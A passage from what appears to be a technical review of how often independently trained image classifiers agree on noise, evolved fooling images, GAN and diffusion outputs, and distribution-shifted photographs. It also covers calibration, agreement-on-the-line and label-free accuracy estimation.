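The assumption $L=10$ may be too generous. In one of Menn and colleagues' tests, changing every pixel value by 0.02 in a carefully chosen direction cut ResNet-50's accuracy on 200 photographs from 83% to zero. If such a change lowers the probability of the right label by 0.5, $L$ must be at least 25. Using $\Phi$ directly, the guarantee is then:

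| Pixel values | $L=10$ | $L=25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 84% | 42% |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | practically 100% | 99.99% |

The top label is certain to stay the same only if all $K$ outputs, not just one, stay within $t$ of their medians and the top label's median probability is more than $2t$ above every other label's. CIFAR-10 has ten outputs, and each may stray further than $t$ from its median 16% of the time, so the lemma guarantees nothing about the label of a CIFAR-10 noise image. The uniform maps for CIFAR-10 are therefore an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the lemma, and "inevitable" is too strong for images this small. The lemma also doesn't cover shuffled photographs, because they are not spread evenly over the space of possible images.

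### Do two networks share the same favourite?

The lemma applies to a single network and doesn't determine which label has the highest median. Two equally smooth networks can therefore each assign one label to all noise images but never agree, because their labels differ.

This is nearly what happened with the four ImageNet networks that Menn and colleagues tested. Four of the six pairs had no label in common, so they could not agree on any noise image. BN-Inception and DenseNet-121 could agree on at most 6.3% of the images, and BN-Inception and VGG-16 on at most 0.2%, so the average over all six pairs is at most 1.1%. The four CIFAR-10 networks all chose between "cat" and "bird", and their average pairwise agreement works out at about 46%, compared with 10% by chance. The noise was of the same kind in both cases and each network was about equally constant in its labels, so agreement differed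 because the CIFAR-10 networks shared favourite labels.

These networks all had different architectures, unlike those in a typical ensemble. Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 labelled nearly all random noise "bird". Dai retrained the network from new random weights and trained other architectures, including VGG-16. They all labelled the noise "bird" too, so Dai suspected that the label comes from the dataset. But two of Menn and colleagues' four networks labelled almost all noise "cat", so the dataset can't be the whole explanation. Differences in training or in the noise may also matter.

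Dai also checked whether biases could be the cause. A bias is a fixed number that the last layer of a network adds to a label's score. If noise activated nothing in the network, the label with the largest bias would get the highest score. However, "bird" did not have the largest bias, and noise contributed substantially to the scores.

Somepalli and colleagues' maps of noise have one row per architecture, so they don't show whether a second DenseNet would also choose "bird". They did compare training runs on images closer to the training data. The supplement to *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* gives the agreement among three runs of each architecture on ordinary test images, on test images altered by changes such as rotation and blur, and on points in the planes through three training images, which are mostly blends of the three:

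| Architecture | Test images | Altered test images | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 96% | 85% | 87% |
| ResNet-18 | 96% | 84% | 84% |
| Vision transformer | 87% | 78% | 75% |
| MLP-Mixer | 83% | 70% | 67% |

Agreement is 9 to 16 percentage points lower on altered images than on ordinary photographs from the training distribution. This fits the claim that agreement rises with similarity to the training data, although accuracy probably also falls on the altered images, which would itself lower agreement. We can't extend the trend to noise, where agreement between two runs could be close to 0% or 100% depending on whether they assign most noise images to the same class.

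### Why more noise images add little

Suppose each of 27 networks gives the same label to every noise image, though the label can differ between networks. If nine networks always output "jellyfish" and no other label is output by more than nine, every noise image has an agreement score of 9/27, or 0.33. A histogram of 10,000 noise images would then be a single bar at 0.33, far above the chance score of about 0.05. The images after the first would add no information, even though the histogram would look like very precise evidence of agreement.

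What varies is the choice of networks. If a newly trained network has a one-in-three chance of preferring "jellyfish", the share of 27 networks that do so has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac13\times\tfrac23}{27}}\approx 0.09 .$$

Repeating the experiment with 27 new networks could easily give 0.24 or 0.42 instead. Training more networks would reduce this uncertainty, but testing more noise images would not.

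The label-frequency baseline shows that none of this agreement depends on the individual image. If one network always outputs label $k$, its agreement with a second network is the share of images that the second one labels $k$. The baseline predicts the same number, so Cohen's kappa is zero, unless the second network also always outputs $k$. In that case observed and expected agreement are both 1, and kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two cases for kappa calculated from which images each classifier gets right.

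Klein and colleagues also prove a result that helps interpret kappa. If one classifier copies another's label with some probability and otherwise picks a label at random, and both use each label equally often, kappa equals the probability of copying. Two networks that each favour certain labels regardless of the image may match often, but their matches show no sign of copying from image to image.

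The measured frequencies come close to this extreme. Given how often BN-Inception and DenseNet-121 used each label, their kappa had to lie between −0.010 and 0.001, whichever images received which labels. BN-Inception labeled all but 7 of the 1,000 images "chain mail", so hardly any of them could show the two models responding to detail in the same way.

Shuffling each network's labels among the images and recalculating the agreement score gives the same kind of baseline for a whole ensemble. In the jellyfish example, the score stays at 0.33 after shuffling. If the real score were clearly higher than the shuffled one, the networks would be responding to something in the individual noise images. Hacohen and colleagues did not make this comparison for their 27 networks.

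Agreement scores can be much higher than 0.33 when classifiers output the same labels most often. If all 27 copies of ResNet-50 had the label frequencies that Menn and colleagues measured for one, two copies would agree on about 64% of noise images even if each drew its labels at random from those frequencies. Where noise ranks by agreement may therefore depend heavily on the architecture.

### Unrecognisable images that several networks label alike

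Some images are unrecognizable to people but get the same label from separately trained networks. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made such images with an evolutionary algorithm. The algorithm altered images at random and, for each category, kept the image that a network had given the highest probability so far. It repeated this for thousands of generations.

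They tried two ways of building the images. The first altered each pixel separately, producing something like television static. After 20,000 generations, the median probability for the intended ImageNet category was only 22%, though 45 categories reached 99%. The second method used a small formula that turns a pixel's position into a colour, which produces symmetry and repeated patterns. Its median reached 88% after 5,000 generations. The same network's median was 87% on real photographs that it classified correctly.

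Nguyen and colleagues then showed the patterned images to networks that had played no part in making them. The supplement to *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives the share of images that received the same top label from both networks:

| Images made with | Shown to | Same top label |
|---|---|---|
| An AlexNet-type network | A copy with different starting weights | 64.4% |
| A small handwritten-digit network | A copy with different starting weights | 46.0% |
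| GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 20.7% |
| AlexNet | GoogLeNet | 17.3% |

The figures for copies are averages over both directions. On ImageNet, the networks were responding to the individual images. A tendency to favour certain labels cannot explain the results, because the researchers made one image for each of the 1,000 categories. If each image's top label is its intended one, the label-frequency baseline is 0.1%, and kappa for the two copies is about 0.64.

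High confidence transferred between networks less often than the label did. Both ImageNet copies gave the shared label a probability of at least 99% for only 6% of the images. When the top labels matched, the original network was almost always more confident.

Agreement was much higher when the algorithm selected for it. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to raise the average output of three networks, CaffeNet, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, they had images with an average probability of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 categories. For the average to be that high, each network must give the category at least 70%, so all three agreed on the label. An agreement detector built from these networks would have accepted all of these images.

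This is a clear counterexample to the idea that networks agree only on images resembling their training data, at least if people judge the resemblance. But the images do share some features with photographs. The one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. A measure based on a network's features might rate such images as close to the training data, since the algorithm selected them for triggering those features. Because they come from a deliberate search, they are also more relevant to attempts to fool a detector than to accidental changes in a camera feed. Nguyen and colleagues did the transfer tests with patterned images only, so it is unclear whether the ones resembling static would transfer as well.

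### Similarity inside the networks

Two networks can give an image different labels even though they process it in similar ways. Researchers measure this similarity, called representation alignment, by checking whether both networks arrange the same images similarly in feature space, for example whether an image has the same nearest neighbours in both. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that networks become more aligned as they improve, even when trained on different tasks, because they are all modelling the same world.

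A LessWrong forum post, *Exploring the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Beyond In-Distribution Data*, extended one of the original tests to two unfamiliar sets of images, ImageNet-O (photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories) and randomly generated images. The author calculated several alignment scores for a group of image models and found that the correlations between the scores stayed high on ImageNet-O but not on the random images. The author concluded from this that the models share a representation of unfamiliar photographs but not of noise, and that they make predictable mistakes on ImageNet-O.

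The difference between photographs and noise is in the same direction as in the four-set comparison. Near-constant output might help explain it. If a network's features hardly change from one noise image to the next, tiny differences decide which images are neighbours, and there is little reason to expect two networks to share those differences. But the evidence is weak, because a correlation between alignment scores shows that they rank pairs of models similarly, not that the models are strongly aligned. The post leaves the details of the calculation to a notebook, and one commenter asked how strongly the correlations supported the hypothesis.

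Later work gives more reason for caution about alignment scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that common scores rise with network size even when similarity does not. It corrects for this by comparing each score with scores computed after random shuffling, much like the shuffled baseline for labels. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappears, but networks still tend to share local neighbourhoods. *Back Into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that alignment between image and text models falls substantially when the comparison grows from about a thousand examples to millions. ImageNet-O has only 2,000 images, so any alignment found on it might also weaken in a larger collection.

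## Agreement on images made by generative models

In the four-set comparison, agreement on generated images fell between agreement on noise and agreement on indoor photographs, but StyleGAN was the only generator tested. Whether agreement on other generated images would also fall in that range depends on how closely they resemble the classifiers' training photographs, and different measures of resemblance give opposite results.

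### How generators make images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns random numbers, often together with a category, into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and estimates which are real. Training repeatedly adjusts the discriminator to tell them apart better, and the generator to make them harder to tell apart. A common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a small part of the variety in its training set.

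A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a photograph $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The value $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so the mixture changes from an almost clean photograph to almost pure noise. The network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also guide each step with a written description.

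A generator trained on a classifier's own training images learns to reproduce the classifier's training distribution. If it did so perfectly, its images would be in-distribution, and classifiers would agree on them as often as on test photographs. StyleGAN was trained this way in the four-set comparison. Stable Diffusion was trained on a much broader collection of captioned images, so its output could be out-of-distribution for an ImageNet classifier even if it matched its own training distribution perfectly.

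### Discriminators, people and Fréchet distance

*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* mostly tested generators trained on the same dataset that the real images came from. The generators in its main tests had very low Fréchet Inception Distances (FIDs), between 1.8 and 3.1. For comparison, *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) reported an FID of 2.47 for real ImageNet photographs, though the two papers may not compute FID identically.

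For ImageNet, each new discriminator was usually trained on 100,000 real and 100,000 generated images. Accuracy was above 98% in nine of the 13 main results, and the lowest was 86%. When both sets of images came from the same generator, accuracy stayed between 50% and 51%, so the discriminators were not finding differences where none existed. The later StyleGAN-XL had a low FID of 2.30, yet discriminators separated its images from photographs with 97% to nearly 100% accuracy.

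Nineteen graduate students with experience in machine learning also judged 32 pairs of images in each of three tasks. Their results differed from both the discriminators' accuracy and the FID:

| Sets compared | FID from ImageNet | Discriminator accuracy | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and U-ViT-H/2 | 2.29 for U-ViT-H/2 | 98% to nearly 100% | Clearly worse than discriminators |
| DiT-XL/2 and U-ViT-H/2 | 2.27 and 2.29 | 86% to nearly 100% | Near chance |
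| EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL | 2.91 and 1.81 | 57% to 75% | About as good as discriminators |

Discriminators mostly use differences in fine detail. A 16-by-16-pixel patch from the centre of an image was enough for 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy fell substantially only when the researchers removed all but the lowest spatial frequencies, which leaves a heavily blurred image.

How well a discriminator separates real from generated images depends on its pretraining. On CIFAR-10, discriminators first trained to classify ImageNet photographs were 89% to nearly 100% accurate, while the same architectures trained from random weights were only 53% to 57% accurate.

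### Why the measures give different answers

With equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible discriminator has an accuracy of

$$\frac12+\frac12\,\sup_A\,|P(A)-Q(A)|,$$

where $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are the probabilities that a real and a generated image belong to a set $A$. Accuracy near 100% means that some set contains nearly all the generated images and almost none of the real ones. The images on either side of the boundary can still look almost identical.

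Suppose a generator reproduced the distribution of photographs perfectly, except that it rounded every pixel value to an even number. A discriminator could tell its images from real photographs by checking for odd values. But rounding would change each pixel value by at most one step out of 256, so the FID would be close to zero and ordinary classifiers would give almost all the images the same labels as without the rounding.

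The Fréchet distance is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to turn into another. A small distance doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly optimal on generated images and nearly as wrong as possible on real ones. This can happen however small the Wasserstein distance is, if the two distributions don't overlap.

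They demonstrated this with 32,200 images that four generators made as counterparts to real ImageNet photographs. The classifier they constructed misclassified 99.25% of the real photographs but at most 0.5% of the generated images. An ordinary classifier with 5% error on both sets would agree with it on at least 94.5% of the generated images but at most 5.75% of the real ones. This is a worst case that relies on the constructed classifier's output changing abruptly between the two sets. Odunlami and colleagues recover a guarantee for classifiers whose output changes smoothly. They also found that the errors of ordinarily trained networks on real and generated images were positively correlated.

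### GAN images as stand-ins for test photographs

GAN images can be good substitutes for test photographs when evaluating ordinary classifiers. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, trained a GAN on the classifiers' training images and had it generate new images for each category. They then used a classifier's accuracy on these images, without adjustment, as the prediction of its accuracy on the real test set.

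They tried this on networks with a range of architectures. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.) On a public benchmark of 756 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the unadjusted predictions had an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in all three groups of networks.

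To find out why this works, Zhang and colleagues computed Fréchet distances within each category, using the classifiers' own features. For all 216 CIFAR-10 networks they examined, the generated images were closer to the test images than the training images were. For the 162 networks with at least 97% training accuracy, the generated images were also closer to the test images than to the training images, even though the GAN had never used the test images.

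A likely reason is that a well-trained network has fitted its training images so closely that it represents them differently from any new image. If so, distance to the training images poorly predicts how a classifier will behave on a new set, and distance to unseen images from the training distribution is more useful.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure agreement, but we can calculate a minimum from accuracy. Two networks that are each 90% accurate on GAN images must agree on at least 80% of them. GAN images of this quality would therefore rank close to the test set, rather than halfway between the test set and noise. The StyleGAN images in the four-set comparison may have been poorer imitations, since ImageNet has larger pictures and more categories than the datasets Zhang and colleagues used.

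The substitution can fail for some classifiers and not others. In one test, the GAN was trained on real images that had been randomly cropped and flipped. Accuracy on its output was a good predictor for networks trained with the same changes, but a poor one for networks trained without them. Zhang and colleagues left out a flower dataset and a pet dataset because their small training sets and uneven categories made it hard to train a GAN.

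### Training on generated images

Ravuri and Vinyals reversed the test by training a ResNet-50 on generated images and measuring its accuracy on real photographs, which they call the classification accuracy score. The generated images replaced the whole ImageNet training set and covered the same categories. One of their generators, BigGAN-deep, was among the best GANs of the time. Another, VQ-VAE-2, compresses images into a code and learns to produce new codes.

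| Training images | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 73.1% |
| Real photographs compressed and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 8.69 | 69.9% |
| New images from VQ-VAE-2 | 38.05 | 54.8% |
| BigGAN-deep, best setting | 11.78 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, least varied setting | 20.75 | 5.1% |

VQ-VAE-2 had a much worse FID than BigGAN-deep but produced better training data. Across BigGAN-deep settings that trade variety for image quality, the correlation between FID and accuracy was only 0.16. The network trained on BigGAN-deep images misclassified every real photograph in four categories: balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas.

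These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, because generated images can have a low classification accuracy score even when classifiers trained on photographs largely agree on them. The score comes from training a classifier on the generated images, so it also depends on how varied they are. Classifiers trained on photographs would easily recognize a thousand excellent but nearly identical pictures of a golden retriever, but a network trained only on those pictures would miss most real retrievers.

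This contrast is sharper with newer generators. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 on 200 ImageNet categories. When the prompts were only category names, a ResNet-50 trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) reached 45.5% accuracy on real photographs, while one trained on images from Qwen-Image (2025) reached 9.9%. Training on real images gave 73.0%. However, images from newer models were easier for classifiers trained on photographs to label.

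Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. When the prompt is short, newer models tend to produce a clearly visible, centred object on a plain or blurred background. More detailed prompts improved variety and training results but did little to improve fine texture.

### Is there any direct evidence on agreement?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often separately trained classifiers agree on a test set made by diffusion models. Adamkiewicz and colleagues come closest, but they report accuracy rather than agreement.

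Their results suggest that agreement could be higher on generated images than on test photographs. If two ImageNet networks were each more than 92.5% accurate on a generated set, both would be correct, and so agree, on more than 85% of it, the agreement rate that Bhojanapalli and colleagues found on test photographs. Agreement would then be higher on the generated images than on photographs from the training distribution, even if a discriminator could separate the two sets perfectly. Researchers could check this by running existing classifiers on existing generated images.

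There is some evidence in the other direction, though it concerns features and not labels. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* (2024) starts from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on natural images without labels. Instead of training an ensemble, it makes $n$ copies of the model and adds a little random noise to the weights of each. The score for an image $x$ is

$$u(x)=2-\frac{2}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x;\theta_k)^{\top}f(x;\theta),$$

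where $f(x;\theta)$ is the original model's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and $\theta_k$ are the altered weights of copy $k$. The score is 0 if the features do not change, and rises as they move apart.

Features changed more on generated images than on photographs. Used as a detector, the score had an average AUROC of 88% over nine generators trained on ImageNet. The AUROC was 94% for BigGAN and StyleGAN-XL but only 77% for DiT, although one version of DiT has almost the same FID as StyleGAN-XL. When the researchers computed the Fréchet distance from DINOv2 features instead, they report that the score worked better on generators with a larger distance.

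This supports the idea that networks differ more on generated images, but the evidence comes from altered copies of one model, not independently trained classifiers. Features can also change a lot without changing the top label. Results for one generator may not apply to another, since each leaves its own traces in its images. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a ResNet-50 identified with 100% accuracy which of four text-to-image models had made an image.

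### Realistic images that split two classifiers

A diffusion model can also search for images on which classifiers disagree. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, choose a category $y$ and two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, and look for an image $x$ that maximises

$$p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x),$$

the difference between the probabilities that the two classifiers give to $y$. At the maximum of 1, $f$ is certain of the category and $g$ rules it out.

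The search starts with Stable Diffusion and the prompt "a photograph of a", followed by the category name. The sampling method adds no further randomness, so the starting noise and the encoded prompt determine the image. The researchers can then calculate how small changes to either would affect the difference in probabilities, and adjust them step by step. Because the diffusion model generates every candidate, the images generally still look plausible. Changing pixels directly would tend to produce imperceptible alterations that cause the classifier to mislabel the image.

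One comparison was between CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it to the text of category names, and a ConvNeXt network trained on ImageNet. The search found images of waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge" and spoons on wooden tables that it labelled "wooden spoon". ConvNeXt gave these labels low probability. In another comparison, ConvNeXt labelled empty wine glasses "goblet", while a vision transformer labelled them "red wine".

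These images come from a deliberate search, as did the patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, so they do not show how often such disagreement occurs by chance. Augustin and colleagues also compared classifiers with different architectures or training methods, which can be expected to disagree more than copies that differ only in random seed. But when they searched a large collection of web images for matches to the four CLIP errors they had highlighted, they found real pictures on which CLIP made the same mistakes, so the disagreements were not limited to generated images.

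## Agreement on natural images that differ from the training set

Many datasets of natural images come from a new source but keep the training categories. Researchers can therefore measure accuracy on them as well as agreement, whereas on noise they can measure only agreement. Accuracy and agreement usually fall together on these datasets, often so regularly that researchers can estimate accuracy from agreement without labels.

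### Agreement and accuracy on held-out images

On images from the training distribution, agreement is often close to accuracy, as *Distributional Generalization* reported for classifiers trained on separate data. The definitions of agreement and accuracy don't require this. Two networks that are each wrong on 30% of images could disagree on no images, if they make identical mistakes, or on 60%, if they are never wrong about the same image.

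Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same match when both networks learned from the same images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared four ways of making the networks differ:

| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
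| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

The rate at which networks disagree doesn't always match their error rate, even on images like those they were trained on. The ImageNet networks that Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared had an error rate of about 24% but disagreed on only 15% of test images. One possible reason is that Jiang and colleagues, like *Distributional Generalization*, mainly studied networks that fit their training images almost perfectly, which ImageNet networks often don't.

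Error and disagreement also match only on average, and differ on individual images. If all the networks give an image the same wrong label, the error is 100% and the disagreement is zero. If 60% of them label an image correctly and the rest scatter over many labels, the error is 40% but nearly 64% of pairs disagree. Over a whole test set, images with more error than disagreement roughly balance those with more disagreement than error. These differences rule out a simple explanation that *Distributional Generalization* considers, in which every network gets the easy images right and guesses at random on the hard ones. With $K$ categories, a guess would match the correct label with probability $1/K$ and another network's guess with the same probability, so error and disagreement would be equal on every image.

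### Calibration as an explanation

Jiang and colleagues explain this balance by calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Let $q_k(x)$ be the share of networks that give image $x$ the label $k$. The ensemble is calibrated for each class if

$$P\big(Y=k \mid q_k(X)=q\big)=q$$

for every label $k$ and every share $q$. For example, of all the images that 80% of the networks label "cat", 80% must really be cats.

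An example with only two categories, cats and dogs, shows why this makes error and disagreement equal. Among the images that 80% of the networks label "cat", two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$. A single network is wrong if it labels a cat "dog", with probability $0.8\times0.2$, or a dog "cat", with probability $0.2\times0.8$, which also adds up to 0.32. The same argument works for any other share, so error and disagreement are equal over the whole dataset.

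Jiang and colleagues prove the result for any number of categories, and show that a weaker condition, calibration averaged over the classes, is enough. If the ensemble is not perfectly calibrated, the gap between average error and average disagreement is at most the calibration error. This limit is loose. When the models differed only in their starting weights, the gap was 0.03 and the limit was about 0.10.

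The theorem also applies to out-of-distribution images, provided the ensemble is calibrated on them. Kirsch and Gal (2022) object in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that this makes the argument circular, because checking calibration on new images requires their labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure accuracy directly.

Calibration may not carry over to these images either. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds scaled-down ImageNet photographs of the same ten categories. Calibration was markedly worse on CINIC-10. On both test sets, it also worsened as they included images with more disagreement, so the theorem offers the least assurance when disagreement is high, which is when a warning would be most useful. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement. Kirsch and Gal conclude that this relationship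 is real but that calibration doesn't explain it.

Jiang and colleagues found mixed results under distribution shift. They used PACS, a dataset that shows the same seven categories as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate, except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

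### Agreement-on-the-line

Earlier work had shown that when many networks are plotted by their accuracy on a familiar test set and on a new one, the points often lie close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues plotted pairs of networks by their agreement on the two sets, and the points often fell on almost the same line. This relation doesn't require agreement and accuracy to be equal.

Their main experiments covered eight distribution shifts:

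- CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2 and ImageNetV2, whose collectors tried to repeat how the original datasets were made
- CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog or snow
- fMoW, satellite images from other times and regions
- iWildCam, wildlife photographs from cameras in other places
- Camelyon17, images of tissue from another hospital

The experiments used 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for each of the other shifts. The networks included many convolutional architectures and several vision transformers. The two networks in a pair could have different architectures.

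The points fit a line better after a probit transform, which replaces a proportion with $\Phi^{-1}$ of it, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so differences near 0% and 100% count for more. The two lines are then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{old}})+b$$

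$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{new}})=a'\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{\text{old}})+b'$$

and the finding is that $a\approx a'$ and $b\approx b'$ whenever accuracy follows a line closely.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and a bias of −0.274. If two networks agree on 80% of ImageNet test images, they should agree on about 71% of ImageNetV2, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.80)=0.842$, $0.972\times0.842-0.274=0.544$, and $\Phi(0.544)=0.71$. The accuracy line has a slope of 0.946 and a bias of −0.309, so a network with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should have about 69% on ImageNetV2.

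The same calculation for all six shifts with a strong linear relation gives:

| New images | Agreement, if 80% on the original test set | Accuracy, if 80% on the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 70% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 68% | 64% |
| ImageNetV2 | 71% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 69% | 68% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 65% | 64% |
| fMoW | 75% | 74% |

Agreement is lower on the new images in every row, as it was for indoor photographs in the four-set comparison. This evidence is much stronger because it covers hundreds of networks and several training sets, and the categories stay the same. CIFAR-10.2 is the only row in which the slopes of the two lines differ by more than sampling error could explain.

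The match between the agreement and accuracy lines seems to be particular to neural networks. Baek and colleagues also tried logistic regression, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods. Agreement was often linear for these too, but its line generally had a different slope and bias from the accuracy line. The calibration theorem can't explain the match for neural networks, because the pairs included networks with different architectures, whose agreement doesn't equal their accuracy.

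### Estimating accuracy without labels

The matching lines give a way to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images. The simpler version, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the familiar test set and on the new images.
2. Fit a line to these agreement rates after the probit transform.
3. Put each network's accuracy on the familiar test set into the equation of that line to estimate its accuracy on the new images.

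ALine-D makes more use of each pair's agreement. Write $u_f$ and $u_g$ for the probit-transformed accuracies of networks $f$ and $g$ on the familiar images, $v$ for their transformed agreement there, and $u'_f$, $u'_g$ and $v'$ for the same quantities on the new images. If both lines have slope $a$ and the same bias, then

$$\frac{u'_f+u'_g}{2}=v'+a\left(\frac{u_f+u_g}{2}-v\right).$$

Everything on the right side of the equation can be measured without labels for the new images. Each pair of networks gives one equation, so three networks give three equations for three unknown accuracies. With more networks, there are more equations than unknowns, and ALine-D finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations.

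Baek and colleagues compared both versions with raw agreement, which simply takes the agreement rate on the new images as the estimate of accuracy. They also tested average thresholded confidence (ATC). This method chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar images above it equals the network's accuracy, then uses the share of new images above the threshold as its estimate. The mean errors, in percentage points, were:

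| New images | ALine-D | ALine-S | Raw agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 5.98 | 1.21 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 6.70 | 1.14 |
| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 8.99 | 1.53 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 7.35 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 6.79 | 11.93 |

If Baek and colleagues' lines apply to the two ImageNet runs with 76% accuracy and 85% agreement, the runs should agree on about 77% of ImageNetV2 images but classify only 64% correctly. Raw agreement would therefore overestimate their accuracy by 13 points. ALine-S would estimate 66%, because it uses agreement only to estimate how much performance drops.

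Neither version works well on iWildCam or Camelyon17. On Camelyon17, networks that were equally accurate on the original images had very different accuracies on images from the new hospital, and the line explained only 26% of the variance in accuracy and 23% of the variance in agreement. On iWildCam, it explained 74% of the variance in accuracy, with a slope of 0.70, and 42% of the variance in agreement, with a slope of 0.41. Users can check the fit for agreement without labels, and a poor fit warns them not to trust the estimate. Baek and colleagues write that ALine-D beats other methods even on these two datasets, but on iWildCam the networks' average confidence had a slightly smaller error, 4.46 points.

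Training dozens of networks to evaluate one would take a lot of computation, so Baek and colleagues also tried ALine-D on copies of a single network saved at different stages of training. The method's mean error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2, somewhat worse than with independently trained networks.

### Altered and corrupted photographs

Altering existing photographs keeps their subject matter the same, while collecting new ones may change it. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* altered CIFAR-10 test images and found that agreement among ResNet-18 runs fell from 96% to 84%, so disagreement quadrupled. Disagreement among MLP-Mixer runs was already much higher on the unaltered images and rose by a factor of only 1.7.

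The four architectures ranked in the same order on both sets. This fits the idea that agreement on new images depends on agreement on familiar ones, though four architectures are too few to test whether the relationship is linear. Some of the alterations were also mild, such as flips and crops, which are common in training.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared independently trained networks with variants taken from a single training run. It measured how far their predicted probabilities differed, using a quantity closely related to mutual information. Independent networks differed most, and the gap was larger on corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption at five intensities. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 categories, the measure was 0.384 for independent networks and 0.153 for copies saved during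 a single run.

How much networks disagree under distribution shift also depends on how they were made. An ensemble of closely related networks may mostly agree on images that independently trained networks would disagree on.

### Models that start from the same pretrained network

This matters more now that developers often start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and adapt it lightly to their task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether the matching lines still appear in this setting. Its main image experiments use CLIP with frozen weights and train only a new final layer, called the head.

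The researchers varied the adapted models by starting the head from different random weights, shuffling the training images, or training on different random subsets. Only different starting weights reliably made agreement follow the same line as accuracy. With the other two methods, the models agreed on new images almost as often as on familiar ones, even though their accuracy fell. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's average error was 15% of the true accuracy with different starting weights, 37% with shuffled images and 36% with random subsets.

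Models with a common origin can agree on unfamiliar images while being wrong more often, which is a serious problem for using agreement as a warning sign. Networks trained from scratch are less prone to this problem, since any of the three sources of randomness was enough to produce matching lines.

With random heads, ALine-D had an average error of 8% on ImageNetV2, compared with 22% for raw agreement and 3% for ATC. On the four image styles in a dataset of household and office objects, its errors were 13% to 18%, while ATC's were 28% to 84%. These comparisons leave out datasets on which agreement didn't closely follow a line. The method was also unreliable for different pretrained models used without adaptation.

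### Tests on more datasets

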